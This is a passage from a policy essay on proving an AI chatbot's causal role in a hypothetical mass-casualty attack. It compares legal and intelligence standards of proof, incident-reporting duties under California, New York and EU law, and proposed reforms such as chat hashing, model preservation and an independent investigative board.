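An intelligence agency can use evidence that would be inadmissible at trial, and it might know things a court doesn't, such as that a foreign handler sent the attacker the same instructions a week before the chatbot did. But it may be unable to explain its conclusion without exposing a source, in which case outsiders have to take much of the finding on trust.

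International investigators are better placed to establish that an attack happened than to establish an AI system's role in it. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate a reported use of chemical or biological weapons. In 2013 such a team found that rockets carrying sarin had struck the Ghouta area of Damascus, but its mandate did not include identifying who fired them. A similar team could confirm which chemical or biological agent killed people and ask an AI company for its logs, but the company could refuse.

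In Syria, the OPCW can also identify perpetrators, a task its members gave it in 2018. Elsewhere, a government investigating an attack on its own territory can ask the organisation for expert help in identifying those responsible. There is no equivalent for biology. Warmbrod points out that the treaty against biological weapons has no international body to implement it, and that there is no clear procedure for investigating the origin of a biological event.

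### How sure does each body have to be?

A criminal court has to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil court a claim usually needs only to be more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. The difference reflects the cost of each kind of mistake. If a false finding would do harm *F* and missing a true one would do harm *M*, making the finding is the better choice when the probability that it is true exceeds

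*F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false finding and a missed one are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, as in a civil court. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Courts don't officially put a number on reasonable doubt, but this calculation shows why the standard has to be demanding. A regulator deciding whether to order a temporary safeguard might think that missing a real danger is four times as bad as a false alarm, and so act when the probability of danger reaches 20%.

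American intelligence agencies report probability and confidence separately. Words such as "likely", which means 55% to 80%, express probability. High, moderate or low confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. An agency could consider it likely that an attacker needed AI, but have low confidence because the claim rests on one informant. On the origin of COVID-19, the FBI favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, while several other agencies favoured natural exposure with low confidence.

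The evidence in the invented case would meet some standards and fail others.

| Claim | Beyond reasonable doubt | Balance of probabilities | Intelligence wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| He used Model A's answer | Probably met | Met | Almost certain, high confidence |
| Without any AI, he would not have attacked in August (53% to 77%) | Not met | Narrowly met | Roughly even to likely, low or moderate confidence |
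| Without Model A, he would not have attacked in August | Not met | Not met | Unlikely, moderate confidence |

The victims would be suing Model A's developer, so the last row describes the but-for test in their case, even though the middle row looks more favorable to them. To win, they would need the court to accept a more forgiving test, such as NESS.

A judge might also bar an expert from presenting the 53% or the 77%, because both rest on estimates rather than measurements. The jury would more likely hear about the notebook, the textbook and the replays, and form its own view. The OPCW's standard in Syria, "reasonable grounds to believe", is less demanding than a criminal court's, so two bodies could publish different conclusions about the same attack without either making a mistake.

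### What the current laws require

Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a model only has to "materially contribute" to a catastrophe for the reporting duty to apply, even if the model wasn't necessary. The bill doesn't define "materially contribute". English courts treat a contribution as material if it is more than negligible. California's standard civil jury instruction describes a substantial factor as more than remote or trivial, but has an optional sentence that excludes conduct if the same harm would have happened without it. If a court read the bill in light of that sentence, it could require the model to have been necessary.

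The law's exclusion for public information covers only what is available in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general model, such as the one behind a chatbot). Model A's developer therefore couldn't use the exclusion by showing that Model B would have given the same answer. The developer could point to the man's textbook, although he hadn't understood the relevant page, because the exclusion depends on whether information is accessible, not on whether this attacker would have used it. The state might reply that a diagnosis of his particular failure is not substantially similar to a general passage in a book. The wording doesn't settle which side is right.

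As a result, the law can exclude AI help that was necessary and cover help that wasn't. It also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The harm must include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The invented attack killed thirty people, so it would qualify only if it also seriously injured at least 21 others or caused that much damage.

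New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same causal wording and exclusion, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026). An earlier version of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a developer, which might have excluded minor help more clearly. The main difference from California is the reporting deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report once it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery.

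The European Union comes closest to a but-for test. *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), part of its AI Act, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident once they have established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats an incident as causal if "without it, the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred". On that reading, the deaths in August could count even if the man would otherwise have attacked different people in December. A provider has to report even when it is only reasonably likely that this test is met.

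But Article 73 would rarely apply to a chatbot, because the high-risk category mainly covers uses such as recruitment and medical devices. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or another listed harm. A contributing cause could arguably meet that definition even if the harm would have occurred without it. The draft guidance does not cover Article 55, so its but-for test may not extend to the models an attacker is most likely to use.

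None of these reports would give victims a finding they could rely on. The California and New York laws keep incident reports out of public records, and New York victims can't sue under the RAISE Act itself. The attorney general enforces the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

### Proposals that could make a finding possible

Companies could keep flagged chats for longer than the current maximum, which is two years at Anthropic. This would help when an attack takes several years to prepare. But a classifier could have missed the man's question in the invented case, and keeping everyone's chats to be sure of having his would give all users less privacy.

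A cheaper option is to store a cryptographic hash of each exchange, a short code computed from the text that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. If the police found a conversation on the man's phone, the company could confirm that it was genuine without having kept a copy. The hash would be useless if no copy of the conversation survived. The hash would also have to cover everything the model received. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the full text put before a model, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents, is usually lost after the request unless somebody logs it.

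Preserving old model versions would make replays possible after a company retires a model. Storing the files of even a model as large as Kimi K3 would cost only a few dozen dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. Keeping the right software and chips in working order for years would cost more, and an old model with weak safeguards might attract thieves. The EU has a partial rule for high-risk systems. After a serious incident, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes, but it does not need their permission.

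Independent investigators could combine logs from several companies with data from the attacker's devices, which no company can do. The closest American model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. It determines a probable cause without assigning blame, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so manufacturers have less reason to withhold information. An equivalent board for AI would need staff who understand the models and staff who understand the weapons, but many people who understand the models work for the companies. It would also have to protect trade secrets and private conversations. If a crash looks deliberate, the NTSB has to give the FBI priority. An AI board with the same rule would have to give the police priority after an attack, and might have to wait for the trial before it could publish.

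A standard disclosure form may be the easiest reform, since Dehghantanha and Homayoun find that providers have no standard way to disclose evidence. California's incident form is a start, but it requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. A company could complete it without identifying the model version or attaching any messages. A more useful form would list the relevant accounts, the times, the model version and settings, the complete exchanges, any safety flags, and the records that no longer exist.

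Companies would object that 72 hours is too short to work out what caused an attack, and that claimants could use the completed form as a ready-made case against them. The objection about time would be easier to meet if companies had to supply only records and someone else judged necessity. The objection about lawsuits is harder to meet, because a company that expects to be sued over its answers may keep fewer records unless the law also sets a minimum.
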